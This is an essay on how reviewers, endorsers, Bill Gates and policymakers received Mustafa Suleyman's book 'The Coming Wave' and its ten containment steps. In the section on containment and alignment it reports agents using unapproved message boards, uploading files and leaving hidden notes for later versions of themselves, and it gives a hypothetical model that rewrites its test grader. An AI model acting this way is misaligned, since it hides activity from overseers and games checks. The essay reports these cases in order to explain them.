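# How Reviewers, Policymakers and AI Safety Researchers Received Mustafa Suleyman's "The Coming Wave"

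## What the book argues and who wrote it

Mustafa Suleyman, a British AI entrepreneur, wrote *The Coming Wave* with the writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar. It came out in September 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The book is about controlling new technology, mainly artificial intelligence and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms and the redesign of existing ones). Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that both could do enormous good but also cause disasters, so societies must keep them under control, even though the history of technology gives little reason to think that this is possible.

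### The authors and the editions

Suleyman dropped out of Oxford to help start a telephone counselling service. In the summer of 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, aiming to reproduce human intelligence in software. Google bought the company in 2014, and Suleyman later became a Google vice president for AI products and policy. He left in 2022 and that year founded Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi, with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, who would also endorse the book. When the book came out in September 2023, he was therefore running a company that built the kind of technology he wanted contained. Axios, in *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), described him as on a mission to convince Washington and Silicon Valley that governments should license powerful AI systems.

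Six months later, in March 2024, Microsoft hired him to head a new division, Microsoft AI, and took on several of Inflection's staff. In November 2025 he announced a team inside the division to work on what he calls "humanist superintelligence" (Axios, *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025). The following spring, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put others in charge of the company's Copilot assistant so that Suleyman could concentrate on building models (The Indian Express, *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push*). He still led Microsoft AI on 1 December 2026, when The News International quoted him saying "we should not build it" about systems that no one can align (*Microsoft executives draw a red line*, 2026).

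Bhaskar's name follows Suleyman's on the title page, after the word "with". He had written *The Content Machine*, a study of publishing, as well as *Curation* and *Human Frontiers*, and he co-founded the digital publisher Canelo. The two men share the copyright, but Suleyman alone is the narrator, who co-founded DeepMind and attended the meetings the book describes. An AI system generated the short prologue, and Suleyman adds underneath that an AI did not write the rest, "although it soon could be".

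Crown published the American hardback, subtitled *Technology, Power, and the Twenty-First Century's Greatest Dilemma*, and The Bodley Head published the British one. For the US paperback of 1 April 2025, Crown changed the subtitle to *AI, Power, and Our Future* and added a new afterword. Between the two editions, Suleyman left the start-up he had founded and became head of AI at one of the largest companies in the world.

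### From "not possible" to "must be possible"

In their review *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs summarize the book's argument through three of its chapter titles. The book opens with "Containment Is Not Possible" and closes with "Containment Must Be Possible" and "Ten Steps Toward Containment". They estimate that three-quarters of the text defends the claim in the first title.

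Suleyman's defence starts from history. Nearly every basic technology, he writes, has become cheaper and easier to use and has then spread everywhere, in what he calls waves. Inventors lose control of their inventions early on. In a passage that Rowe (2025) reprinted for the publisher in *From the Page*, Edison means the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and is horrified when customers want music, and the makers of refrigerators have no idea that their coolant gases will damage the ozone layer. Suleyman uses the term "containment problem" for the way powerful technologies spread and have effects that nobody foresaw or can fully control. Attempts to refuse a technology have a poor record. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, a wiki summary of the book, lists among his cases resistance to the printing press and the crossbow, and the Tokugawa shoguns' exclusion of foreign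 technology from seventeenth-century Japan, none of which worked in the long run.

Suleyman argues that the next wave is more dangerous than the earlier ones. He expected in 2023 that AI would reach human-level performance "across a very wide range of tasks" within three years. He fears cyberattacks, automated wars and engineered pandemics. He grants that each may be unlikely, but bases his case on the damage even one would do. His most vivid evidence is a seminar shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, at which a professor explained that a DNA synthesiser now cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and could fit on a bench in a garage. The professor concluded that a single person could probably kill a billion people. The others in the room squirmed and looked for reasons why it could not be true, and then they and Suleyman went to dinner.

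Suleyman calls this reflex "pessimism aversion", the habit, common among elites, of looking away from bleak conclusions. The idea is awkward for the book's reception because it offers an explanation in advance for why anyone would disagree. In the same chapter, though, Suleyman asks people to prove him wrong.

Suleyman argues that four features make the coming wave unusually hard to contain: asymmetry (a small group can do harm out of proportion to its size), hyper-evolution (the technology improves very fast), omni-use (one tool serves almost any purpose) and autonomy (systems act with less and less human direction).

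Suleyman and Bhaskar also name three strong incentives to keep building. Governments compete, and a country that gave up AI would leave the advantage to its rivals. Companies and investors expect huge profits. Scientists work in an open, decentralised research culture that no single authority can halt. Prestige is part of the rivalry between states. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an extract from the book, Suleyman (2023) writes that every country wants to be at the technological frontier, partly out of national pride. The same countries want to restrain the technology because they fear what it will do to them.

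Suleyman sees the nation-state as the most important actor in any attempt to contain the coming wave of technology. But he expects the wave to weaken states through disinformation, lost jobs, new kinds of violence and catastrophic accidents, just when they are most needed.

Two bad outcomes follow. If the technology spreads freely, sooner or later someone uses it to cause a catastrophe. If frightened governments try to prevent this by any means, they will have to watch everyone all the time, creating a surveillance dystopia. Suleyman does not see giving up the technology as a way out, because he thinks bans and moratoriums are unlikely to hold and argues that societies that stop developing technology tend to collapse. This is the dilemma in the book's original subtitle. He hopes for a "narrow path" between catastrophe and dystopia, a balance of openness and closure that avoids both.

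In "Containment Must Be Possible", the argument shifts from a forecast to a need. The forecast that containment is not possible rests on evidence from history and incentives, and needing containment does not make it feasible. Lily Jamali raised this tension with Suleyman in Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023). It is already plain in the first chapter, where containment is not possible "on the face of it" but has to be possible for everyone's sake.

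The idea that some technologies are easier to contain than others connects the two halves. The 2023 extract lists questions for telling them apart. Governments could ban CFCs, the gases that thinned the ozone layer, partly because industry had cheaper and safer substitutes ready. Technologies that stay expensive, like fighter jets, are easier to contain than those that become cheap, like transistors. Single-purpose tools are easier to control than tools with thousands of uses, and software spreads more easily than hardware. AI is hard to contain by nearly all of these measures, because it is general, consists largely of code, and gives whoever leads in it a large economic and military advantage. One exception is that making advanced chips depends on scarce and highly concentrated materials, machines and knowledge, which Suleyman thinks helps containment in the near term.

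Suleyman calls regulation essential but does not think it is enough on its own. Regulators write rules for dangers they can anticipate. Rules do not stop accidents or determined criminals, and they do not change the financial rewards or the rivalry between states. He treats the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, as a start.

### The ten steps

The last chapter contains the programme. Its steps run outward from code and DNA, through companies and governments, to treaties and the general public.

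1. **Technical safety.** Governments and companies pay for far more safety engineering, in an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme.
2. **Audits.** Inspectors test AI systems and check that the safety measures work as their makers claim.
3. **Choke points.** Governments use the few places where supply is concentrated, advanced chips above all, to slow development and buy time.
4. **Makers.** Critics of the technology join in building it, and design controls into it from the start.
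5. **Businesses.** Companies adopt forms of ownership and governance that tie profit to a social purpose.
6. **Government.** States build technology themselves, learn to understand it, and license and regulate it.
7. **Alliances.** Countries agree on common limits, in a treaty comparable to those on nuclear weapons.
8. **Culture.** Researchers and engineers own up to failures and share what they learn from them.
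9. **Movements.** Citizens organise and put pressure on everyone else in the list.
10. **Coherence.** The people who carry out the other nine make them fit together, so that each measure strengthens the rest.

*Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (2023), 80,000 Hours' summary of a podcast interview, describes the tenth step differently, as a warning against relying too much on delay, with the aim of reaching a new and fairly stable balance. The two versions are compatible. Suleyman treats delay as a way to gain time for the other measures, and he does not expect containment ever to be finished, so societies would have to stay on the narrow path for good.

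Suleyman gives all ten steps the same standing. But legislators could write an export control on chips or an audit requirement within a year or two, while building a mass movement or persuading rival powers to sign a treaty is a very different kind of task.

### Containment, alignment and misalignment

Much of the argument about the book turns on three words that people often run together.

The book's glossary defines containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies", using technical, legal and political means together. The worldwide phase-out of CFCs is a clear example, since governments closed down a harmful technology that was already in general use. Suleyman warns against picturing containment as a sealed box, which he would reserve for extreme cases such as rogue malware or pathogens. He thinks of containment in general as a set of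 guardrails that steer technology and are strong enough to stop a runaway disaster.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers and users intend. Suppose a man asks an assistant program to book him the cheapest flight to Lisbon. If it books the flight without also signing him up for a credit card that would have cut the fare, the program is aligned in this case, because it did what he meant as well as what he typed.

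Misalignment occurs when a system pursues something other than what people intended. OpenAI gave a real example in September 2026. Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident* reports the company's disclosure that some of its agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had communicated through unapproved message boards and uploaded files to the internet. OpenAI also found that a system had altered its own working notes to leave messages for a later version of itself. Asked about this finding, Suleyman said that nobody yet knew why. The behaviour still counts as misalignment because it departed from what OpenAI intended.

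An AI model can be aligned or contained without being both. For example, a laboratory might run a new model on computers with no outside connection, and the model might rewrite the program that marks its test problems instead of solving them. That model is misaligned but contained, because the staff can see what happened and switch it off. Another developer might build a model to do faithfully whatever its user asks, then put the finished files online for anyone to copy. If a criminal downloads them and asks for help with extortion software, the model is still aligned, because it does what its user wants, as the developer designed it to. But it is not contained, because nobody can call back the copies.

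The extortion case is much closer to the book's main worry than the laboratory one. Suleyman told Rob Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that the chief threat to the nation-state was "the proliferation of power", and that the models' existence was not in itself the danger.

Suleyman has since narrowed his use of "containment". In the book, he wants to contain a whole technology, spread across companies, armies and garages. By January 2026, when NDTV Profit's *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) reported his remarks on X, he was applying the word to a single AI system. Containment meant setting and enforcing limits on what the system can do, while alignment meant that it reflects human values and acts in humanity's interest. Alignment without enforceable limits, he wrote, amounts to "asking nicely". In TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman*, an Italian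 account of an interview later that year, he asks for restrictions on a system's autonomy, the tools it can reach and the environment in which it runs. These are measures for a laboratory or a software company, which could fail at them even if a government succeeded with export controls or a treaty. His essay for Microsoft AI, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, calls for both containment and alignment, and in it he admits that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how anyone could guarantee that such a system is safe.

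Readers responded to the book in five main ways. Reviewers and many well-known endorsers, including Bill Gates, praised it. Politicians, officials and military readers drew on it in their own work. Some critics thought Suleyman overstated the danger. Others accepted the danger but doubted the ten steps. Mitcham and Fuchs, for example, called many of the proposals naive. Readers concerned with AI safety objected that a book about losing control of technology passed too quickly over AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

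## The praise: reviewers, endorsers and Bill Gates

People who liked *The Coming Wave* mostly gave the same reasons. Suleyman had helped to build modern AI, so he knew what he was describing. He explained it clearly, compared it with earlier technologies, and ended with steps that governments and companies could take.

Trade reviewers, who write for bookshops and libraries before a book comes out, put most weight on Suleyman's experience. Kirkus Reviews gave the book a star, its mark for titles it thinks exceptional. Its reviewer concedes that the head of an AI company seems a strange person to warn against AI, but counts this in his favour because his fear comes from expertise. The reviewer's most frightening example is a disgruntled person who uses off-the-shelf AI to make a deadly virus. The reviewer sees a culture of caution among AI researchers as the key step among Suleyman's proposals,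 and adds that he thinks all of them would be extremely hard to carry out.

Publishers Weekly called the book a "shrewd debut" in July 2023, though its reviewer thought Suleyman's account of DeepMind's achievements could seem self-serving. The reviewer presented regulation as the key to avoiding dystopia, including government licences for the most advanced systems and a reliable off switch in every AI. Both reviewers chose a favourite among Suleyman's ten steps, which he does not rank.

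The reviewer for the Popular Science Books blog, who gave the book four stars, had expected AI to spoil school essays and replace many office jobs but had struggled to see any threat to human existence. The reviewer believed Suleyman's far scarier account because "he knows what he's talking about". The reviewer for the Society of Professional Economists found valuable and important content in the book, including a refreshing acceptance that growth remains possible. But this reviewer disliked the style and was relieved to learn that an AI had written the grandiose prologue.

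Suleyman's experience is a good reason to trust him on AI, because he had watched AI systems improve from inside a leading laboratory, which few authors could claim. It is a weaker reason to trust him on synthetic biology, where he had no comparable experience, or on the future of the nation-state, which nobody has experienced. He also had a stake in the industry he was describing. One reader on the book-review site Goodreads thought the view from inside the industry was quite poor, and summed up the book as an insider arguing that someone is going to develop this technology "and it should be them".

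### The Washington Post and Bloomberg reviews

The fullest favourable review appeared in the *Washington Post* on publication day, 5 September 2023. Its author, Noah Giansiracusa, is a professor of mathematics and data science at Bentley University who had written a book on how algorithms create and prevent fake news. His review, *We can’t stop AI, but here’s how we might shape its effects* (Giansiracusa, 2023), begins with doubts about ChatGPT. He wrote that chatbots were expensive to run and stated falsehoods with confidence, and that Microsoft's attempt to reinvent web search with them had not weakened Google's position. He thought it too early to say whether they were a fad.

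Giansiracusa recommends the book anyway, because he thinks its argument does not depend on chatbots. He sees AI as the third stage of data science, after traditional statistics and the "big data" of the early 2000s, which let companies predict purchases and let Barack Obama's 2008 campaign decide where to put its effort. In the current stage, computers act on their predictions and generate new data. Suleyman instead contrasts the internet, which made it easy to broadcast information, with the coming wave, which makes it easy to act on information and so spreads power to more people. Giansiracusa finds this view reasonable and helpful because it directs attention away from individual products and towards what a group of technologies lets people do. He is also convinced that the technologies speed each other up.

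This makes the argument sturdier but also harder to refute. Even if ChatGPT turned out to be debris, as Giansiracusa puts it, Suleyman could still say the wave was coming.

Doomsday prophecy is popular in parts of the technology industry, and Giansiracusa was especially glad that Suleyman left out Hollywood robot takeovers. "HAL and Skynet begone!" he wrote, referring to the murderous computers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films. He preferred the book's attention to politics and economics. Readers who worry about misalignment later criticized Suleyman for the same choice.

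Giansiracusa also praises the ten steps as concrete, broad and balanced. Suleyman rejects the extreme libertarianism of investors such as Peter Thiel and wants strong regulation and international cooperation, but he recognises that governments are short-sighted and that regulation fails in many ways. He says more than most people in his industry about how the prospect of profit encourages dangerous risks, though he doesn't go as far as AI's harshest anti-capitalist critics. Giansiracusa thinks Suleyman's ideas on tax and company structure deserve more attention.

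His reservations come near the end, and he says they do not detract much from the book's value:

- Suleyman takes exponential progress as a given when it is not.
- He underplays the human cost of building AI systems.
- He describes his own efforts to raise the alarm and omits many people who had been doing so for years. Giansiracusa calls it "particularly egregious" that he neither mentions nor cites any of the women whom *Rolling Stone* had recently profiled.
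- He suggests that developers should not distribute AI systems widely, although many experts think open release is the best way to find and fix their problems.

At least two of these matter more than Giansiracusa allows. "Hyper-evolution" is one of the four features that make the wave hard to contain, and if progress slows, governments have more time and Suleyman's case loses much of its urgency. The disagreement about open-source AI (systems that anyone may copy, run and change) is also about containment. Defenders of openness argue that many outsiders can find flaws that a company would miss or hide. That works well for ordinary software, because the developer can send out a repair, but a criminal can keep the old copy of a published AI model. Suleyman's answer to hidden flaws is outside audits, the second of his steps, which depend on inspectors who are as good at finding flaws as the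 public would be.

The book's omission of earlier researchers also weakens its idea of pessimism aversion, which is easier to believe if readers do not know that those researchers had spent years pointing out the bleak conclusions.

The historian Niall Ferguson reviewed the book in a Bloomberg column in the summer of 2023, calling it dazzling and "the book you cannot afford not to read". Ferguson was interested that Suleyman had not started out as a data scientist. Suleyman had worked for Ken Livingstone, the left-wing mayor of London, and had dealt with the United Nations, which Ferguson thought gave him insight into how politicians would respond to AI.

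Ferguson agrees with Suleyman's diagnosis, including the four features, and makes the dilemma more concrete. As he reads Suleyman, a growing share of humanity may have to choose between failing states like Lebanon and Chinese-style dictatorships with AI surveillance. Ferguson himself expects AI to make wars deadlier by making weapons more accurate. He thinks the most immediate danger is to elections, because an AI system could learn from each voter's replies which messages change their mind.

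For remedies, though, Ferguson looks mainly outside the book, to an article that Suleyman had just written for *Foreign Affairs* with Ian Bremmer, founder of the political consultancy Eurasia Group. It proposes a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the body that governments set up in 2009 to monitor global finance. Ferguson suspects readers may despair at the thought of regulating AI as badly as finance. He prefers the article's suggestion that Washington and Beijing borrow monitoring and verification methods from arms control. The suggestion surprised him because he had gathered from *The Coming Wave* that Suleyman thought little of comparisons with nuclear weapons. But he also notices that Suleyman's best examples of successful containment, the nuclear non-proliferation regime and the ban on chemical and biological weapons, come from the Cold War.

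American sanctions had cut China off from the most advanced chips, a choke point of the kind Suleyman wants governments to use. Ferguson asks whether this only puts Xi Jinping in the position of Stalin when the United States alone had the atomic bomb. Stalin responded by getting his own. If the comparison holds, two of the ten steps conflict, because restricting a rival's chip supply gives it a reason to race and makes the treaty harder to reach. Suleyman would presumably reply that the restrictions allow time for negotiation, but that helps only if both sides use the time to talk.

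Ferguson ended the column with a warning to Suleyman. In 1946 Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the building of the bomb, argued for an international authority over atomic technology. Ferguson feared that Suleyman, who like Oppenheimer had a left-wing past, might one day have it held against him.

Most buyers saw only a few words of these reviews, in the paperback. Book Marks, a site that collects reviews, rates Giansiracusa's review a "Rave" and quotes none of his reservations. The British paperback quotes only eight words of it, all praise. Its extract from Ferguson's column ends with "Brilliant", but Ferguson used that word to describe Suleyman, in a sentence telling him to take care.

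The paperback quotes ten newspapers and magazines, some of which endorse the book more strongly than others. The *New York Times* calls it a "sweeping look" and says that Suleyman is intimately familiar with the technologies, companies and people involved, but neither comment is a judgement on whether he is right. The *New Statesman* goes further, calling the book "convincing" and saying that politicians and lawmakers should listen to people like him. The *Financial Times* recommends it as a good place to start for anyone confused by the furore over AI. In a longer extract that Penguin Random House uses in the United States, the *Guardian*'s reviewer recalls the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's saying about pessimism of the intellect and optimism of the will, and credits Suleyman with both.

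### The endorsers

The book's website carries praise from thirty-one named people, in addition to press reviews. The table groups these people by the work they are best known for. Some could fit in two groups. Eric Lander, for example, is a biologist who also served as a White House science adviser.

| Group | Number | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|
| Former politicians and officials | 6 | Al Gore, David Miliband, Ehud Barak, Kevin Rudd, Angela Kane, Jason Matheny |
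| Specialists in politics, foreign policy and law | 6 | Graham Allison, Meghan O'Sullivan, Ian Bremmer, Geoff Mulgan, Martha Minow, Jack Goldsmith |
| Economics, management and psychology | 5 | Nouriel Roubini, Erik Brynjolfsson, Jeffrey Sachs, Andrew McAfee, Daniel Kahneman |
| Technology executives | 4 | Bill Gates, Eric Schmidt, Reid Hoffman, Qi Lu |
| Writers, historians and broadcasters | 4 | Yuval Noah Harari, Anne Applebaum, Alain de Botton, Stephen Fry |
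| AI researchers | 2 | Fei-Fei Li, Stuart Russell |
| Biologists | 2 | Eric Lander, Kevin Esvelt |
| Computer security and technology criticism | 2 | Bruce Schneier, Tristan Harris |

Twelve of the thirty-one endorsers have spent their careers in government or studying it, which fits a book that treats the nation-state as the main actor. Four do research in AI or biology, the two fields at the centre of the book. The list is therefore better evidence that people in politics found the book useful than that its technical claims are right.

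The endorsers also describe the book rather differently. Harari says the technology may destroy us if we fail to manage it, while Gates calls AI "an incredibly exciting opportunity" that needs some thought. De Botton predicts that the book will seem conservative in twenty years. Esvelt comes closest to the book's argument, describing a course between catastrophes that anyone could cause and inescapable surveillance.

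The most interesting remarks on the remedies are modest. McAfee, a management researcher at MIT, admires Suleyman for admitting that no simple three-point plan exists. O'Sullivan, who directs a centre for international affairs at Harvard, describes a series of incremental efforts that could change how people develop these technologies if everyone undertakes them together. This is close to Suleyman's tenth step, coherence, which depends on the same uncertain condition.

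Such lists are limited as evidence because a publisher sends a book to people likely to enjoy it and prints the praise from those who did. Nobody outside the publishing house knows how many declined or never replied. Mitcham and Fuchs, in their critical review for Issues in Science and Technology, were already calling the book "much endorsed and promoted".

### The investors among them

At least four of the thirty-one had worked with Suleyman or invested in his company. Bremmer had written the *Foreign Affairs* article with him. Gates, Schmidt and Hoffman had invested in Inflection's first funding round, of $225 million, in early 2022. They also led a $1.3 billion round with Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, which Inflection AI (2023) announced on 29 June 2023, about ten weeks before the book came out.

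Buyers could learn little of this from the endorsements. The website fairly describes Hoffman as co-founder of "LinkedIn and Inflection", but the 2025 British paperback mentions only LinkedIn. Gates appears as co-founder of Microsoft, and Schmidt as a former chief executive of Google.

Their investments gave the three a financial interest in Suleyman's reputation. They had also already judged him worth backing, so their praise for the book repeats that judgement rather than independently supporting it. Schmidt, who wrote that nobody is better placed than Suleyman to outline the risks and rewards of AI, had a stake in the company Suleyman was running.

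The investors' praise may still be sincere. People tend to invest in founders they admire, and would probably praise a founder's book even without owning shares. Gates had also publicly expressed enthusiasm for the product. Shin and Kahn (2023), in *Bill Gates, along with Eric Schmidt and Nvidia, just minted another A.I. unicorn*, quote him saying in May 2023 that whoever wins the race for a personal AI agent will replace search engines, office software and Amazon. At least one investor in the first round, Demis Hassabis, does not appear among the endorsers.

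Suleyman argues for licences, audits and limits on chips. These would cost a young AI company money and slow it down, but if it has already raised $1.5 billion, licences can also protect it from competitors that have not.

The deal also complicates the favourable picture of Suleyman as a repentant insider. Inflection said it would spend the money on a cluster of 22,000 advanced Nvidia chips. On the day of the announcement, Suleyman told an audience that the cluster would let the company train models at least ten times larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. He was about to publish a book warning that such systems improve too fast to control. His defence is the fourth of the ten steps, that critics of the technology should help build it. This position is coherent, but anyone who wants to build AI could use the same defence.

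### Bill Gates, 2023 to 2026

Gates's support is the best known and changed the most. In July 2023, two months before the book appeared, he published an essay on the risks of AI that reads almost like an advance rebuttal of it. *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) reports his argument that societies had coped with frightening inventions before. They adopted speed limits, safety standards and licences for cars instead of banning them. He said the rules against spreading nuclear weapons, despite their faults, had prevented the all-out nuclear war his generation feared. He opposed a pause in AI development because criminals would not pause. *Bill Gates Calls AI's Risks 'Real But Manageable'* (Slashdot, 2023) quotes his conclusion that the best reason to expect success is that "we have done it before".

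Suleyman sees mostly failures of control in the same past, with a few exceptions such as CFCs. Gates doesn't mention this disagreement in his endorsement for the publisher, where he calls the book "an excellent guide for navigating unprecedented times". The front cover of the British paperback quotes only the word "Excellent".

Gates gave his main endorsement in the essay *My favorite book on AI*, published on 4 December 2024. He wrote that when people asked him over the past year how worried they should be about AI, he had told them to read *The Coming Wave*. He said he recommended it more than any other book on AI, "to heads of state, business leaders, and anyone else who asks". He did not name the heads of state, and his recommendation does not show that any of them read it.

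Gates thought most coverage had concentrated on AI and missed what set the book apart, its focus on the convergence of AI with gene editing, DNA synthesis and other biotechnology. He also thought probably nobody was as qualified to write about AI as Suleyman, who was there in 2016 when DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best players of the board game Go. He praised Suleyman as a serious intellectual who could draw parallels across centuries of science.

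Gates set out three risks that he often raises in conversation:

- **Economic disruption.** AI could change work quickly in most industries, including office jobs that had seemed safe from automation.
- **The control problem.** It is hard to make sure that AI systems remain aligned with human values and interests as they become more advanced.
- **Misuse by bad actors.** People who mean harm become more capable with AI, for instance of cyberattacks, of making biological weapons or of compromising national security.

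He wrote that the last of these leads to the biggest challenge of the time, containment, and that solving containment first would create the stability and trust needed for everything else.

By 2024 Gates had moved a long way towards Suleyman's view. In 2023 he had used nuclear weapons as an example of a danger that governments had learned to manage. A year later he contrasted them with AI and biotechnology, saying that states could guard nuclear weapons with physical security and strict access controls, whereas the new tools are cheap, widely available and usable in private. Gates does not say that the book changed his mind, but it probably played some part, since he had been recommending it for a year.

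Suleyman's containment covers a whole technology and everything that might go wrong with it, while Gates ties it mainly to criminals and terrorists and lists the control problem separately. Gates doesn't mention the surveillance dystopia that is half of Suleyman's dilemma. Gates is also more pessimistic about oversight. He thinks it is nearly impossible to detect or monitor the development of these technologies, whereas Suleyman puts some hope in audits and choke points.

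Gates and Suleyman differ most clearly over whether to delay AI. The historian Harari had argued that people should learn to trust one another before they develop advanced AI. Gates replied that if he had a "magic button" that could slow everything down for 30 or 40 years while humanity worked on trust and common goals, he might press it, but no such button exists. Suleyman expects societies that give up new technology to collapse, so he would have reason not to press it.

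Harari's remark points to a problem with Gates's claim that containment will produce trust. Gates's own summary of Suleyman's programme includes new global treaties and "historic cooperation" among governments, companies and scientists, and it is hard to see how rivals would agree to these without already trusting each other a good deal. Gates partly admits the difficulty. He writes that readers of the recommendations might wonder whether anyone can accomplish them all in time, and that it would hardly be fair to criticise Suleyman for not solving so complex a problem alone.

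Gates's recommendation spread widely. Hetzner (2024), in *Bill Gates wants to help ‘make sense of the world around you’*, told *Fortune* readers that the book was one of four on Gates's Christmas list. The following month, Khan (2025) opened a Bangladeshi newspaper column, *If you could read one book on AI to understand the future*, with the recommendation. Penguin put Gates's words at the top of its sales page. Many people therefore saw the same opinion several times and may have mistaken it for several opinions. But one commenter under Slashdot's *Bill Gates Recommends Four Books That 'Make Sense of the World'* found it too convenient that one of the world's richest men should put "the latest sales gimmick" at the centre of his list.

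By the time of this essay, Suleyman had left Inflection for Microsoft, which Gates co-founded. Gates mentions both jobs but not his own investment in Inflection. He has had a conflict of interest in judging the book since it came out.

Gates published a longer and darker essay in August 2026. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, quotes him as saying "we need time to prepare" for social, political and economic upheaval, and reports that he saw no plan for the transition. The remark is striking because he had opposed any pause three years earlier, although wanting more time is not the same as asking for a halt. Two of his three risks, lost jobs and stronger criminals, carry over from 2024, and he again warned that AI would make it easier to design a deadly disease. The control problem is no longer one of the three, but Axios' *Bill Gates sounds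 the alarm on AI transition* reports that he still wrote of systems that humans might struggle to control.

The new risk is that AI could stunt children's development and replace human relationships. Gates worries about AI companions that are always available, never get angry and never push people outside their comfort zone. Inflection had described Pi, the chatbot he helped finance in 2023, as "a kind and supportive companion".

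### Prizes, bestseller lists and readers' ratings

*The Coming Wave* was a *New York Times* and *Sunday Times* bestseller. Its American publisher describes it as the winner of the Inc. Non-Obvious Book Award. It was also a finalist for two business book prizes, one run by Porchlight and the other by the *Financial Times* with Schroders. The *Economist*, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, CNN, Bloomberg, *Prospect*, the *Sunday Times* and several others included it in their lists of the year's best books.

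Bestseller lists compare books' sales over a short period, so a place on one doesn't show a book's total sales or how many buyers finished it. The prizes and shortlists come mostly from the business press, whose judges look for books that executives will find useful and readable. The judges do not check forecasts, and they could not have checked this book's in 2023.

In January 2026 the book had an average of 3.8 out of five on Goodreads, from 14,672 ratings. Of those readers, 9,518 (just under 65 per cent) gave it four or five stars, another 27 per cent gave it three, and about 8 per cent gave it one or two. On Apple Books it averaged 4.1, but from only 165 ratings.

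These ratings come from people who chose a book on AI and then chose to rate it, so they are not a representative sample of the public. They also don't separate agreement from enjoyment, since a reader who liked the history but rejected the forecast might still give four stars.

The written reviews on Goodreads are more informative, and a fair number of them agree with the warning but complain about the writing or the solutions. Morgan Blackledge gave the book five stars and found Suleyman very convincing about the danger of AI combined with synthetic biology, but "much much less" convincing about how to contain it. Graeme Newell liked the storytelling but thought the book lacked dissenting voices. Sebastian Gebski thought that Suleyman argued for and against regulation without making up his mind. Laurent Franckx thought the book should have been an essay and put the excess at 90 per cent,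 but he found the framework for containment in the final chapters worth reading.

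## How politicians, officials and military readers used the book

Suleyman needed readers who held office, because four of the ten steps in his containment plan fall largely to governments. A reviewer writing for information professionals recalls that Suleyman told the *Guardian* around publication that the book was a provocation, meant to call attention to the plan.

There is plenty of evidence that people in public life recommended *The Coming Wave*, but much less that officials or legislators cited it in support of an argument. The clearest citation is of an article Suleyman wrote the same year rather than the book. There is no good evidence that the book led a government to do anything it would not otherwise have done.

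### Why the book appealed to people in government

Suleyman presents AI as a threat to the state. A *Book review* on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI safety, quotes his claim that AI, synthetic biology and other advanced technologies "could present an existential threat to nation-states". The publisher's page for Suleyman and Bhaskar's audiobook describes a threat to "the grand bargain of the nation-state", roughly that citizens accept the state's power in return for order and security. It also describes fragile governments sleepwalking into disaster. An official who had thought of AI as an issue of economic growth or privacy could read in the book that it might leave governments unable to govern.

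Governments already have departments for the dangers Suleyman describes. Intelligence agencies watch terrorists, health ministries prepare for epidemics, and armies plan for cyberattacks. His remedies are mostly extensions of familiar tools, such as licences, export controls and treaties. Ministers would have had much less to act on in a book about machines seizing power on their own.

That is also a reason to be somewhat cautious about the enthusiasm. People who work in government are likely to welcome an argument for stronger government. Suleyman warns that frightened states may turn to mass surveillance, but hardly any of the endorsements from public figures mention this half of his dilemma. One exception is from Rory Stewart, a former British cabinet minister, who is quoted on the audiobook page as praising a course "between AI catastrophe and dystopia".

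The book's appeal crossed party lines. The same page quotes William Hague, a Conservative former foreign secretary, calling it "excellent" in *The Times*, and David Miliband, a Labour former foreign secretary, calling it vital. The *Sunday Times* reviewer wanted it in "every government minister's in-tray". In the United States, the book's Apple Books listing names Politico Playbook, a newsletter about Washington politics, among the publications that chose it as a book of the year. Linda Manney reviewed it in November 2025 for Democrats Abroad, the Democratic Party's organisation for Americans living in other countries. She highlighted the last chapter's guidelines, which she described as ranging from the local to the global.

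The book's timing also helped its reception. *Book review* (2024), by Richard Chartres, a former Bishop of London, for the *Church Times*, introduced the book by recalling two recent events, President Biden's executive order on AI and the British prime minister's international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He thought anyone who wanted a clear explanation of the excitement could not do better than read Suleyman.

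### What the endorsers from public life singled out

The website for *The Coming Wave* prints longer versions of the endorsements than the covers do, and they show what each person found useful.

| Endorser | Position given on the website | What the endorsement picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Kevin Rudd | Former prime minister of Australia | What the technologies mean for geopolitics; a "masterclass for policymakers" |
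| Ehud Barak | Former prime minister of Israel | The movement between the big picture and the details; clear recommendations for leaders |
| David Miliband | Former British foreign secretary | An education for people who do not understand the technology and a challenge to those who do |
| Al Gore | Former US vice president | Suleyman's insight as a technologist and entrepreneur; the depth of research |
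| Angela Kane | Former UN high representative for disarmament affairs | The history of industrial development; Suleyman's own story and his calm, ethical tone |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of RAND, and former head of a US intelligence research agency | The "containment challenge"; recommendations for policymakers and security experts |
| Meghan O'Sullivan | Director of Harvard's Belfer Center | War, geopolitical upheaval and the erosion of the nation-state; a series of incremental measures |

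Matheny's endorsement carries the most weight on policy. His research organisation, RAND, advises the American government on defence, and he had been assistant director of national intelligence. He says one of the greatest challenges facing the world is to devise forms of governance that keep the benefits of AI and biotechnology while avoiding catastrophe, and he calls Suleyman's recommendations constructive. O'Sullivan is the only one of the seven to mention the erosion of the nation-state, although that is the part of the book most directly about their former jobs.

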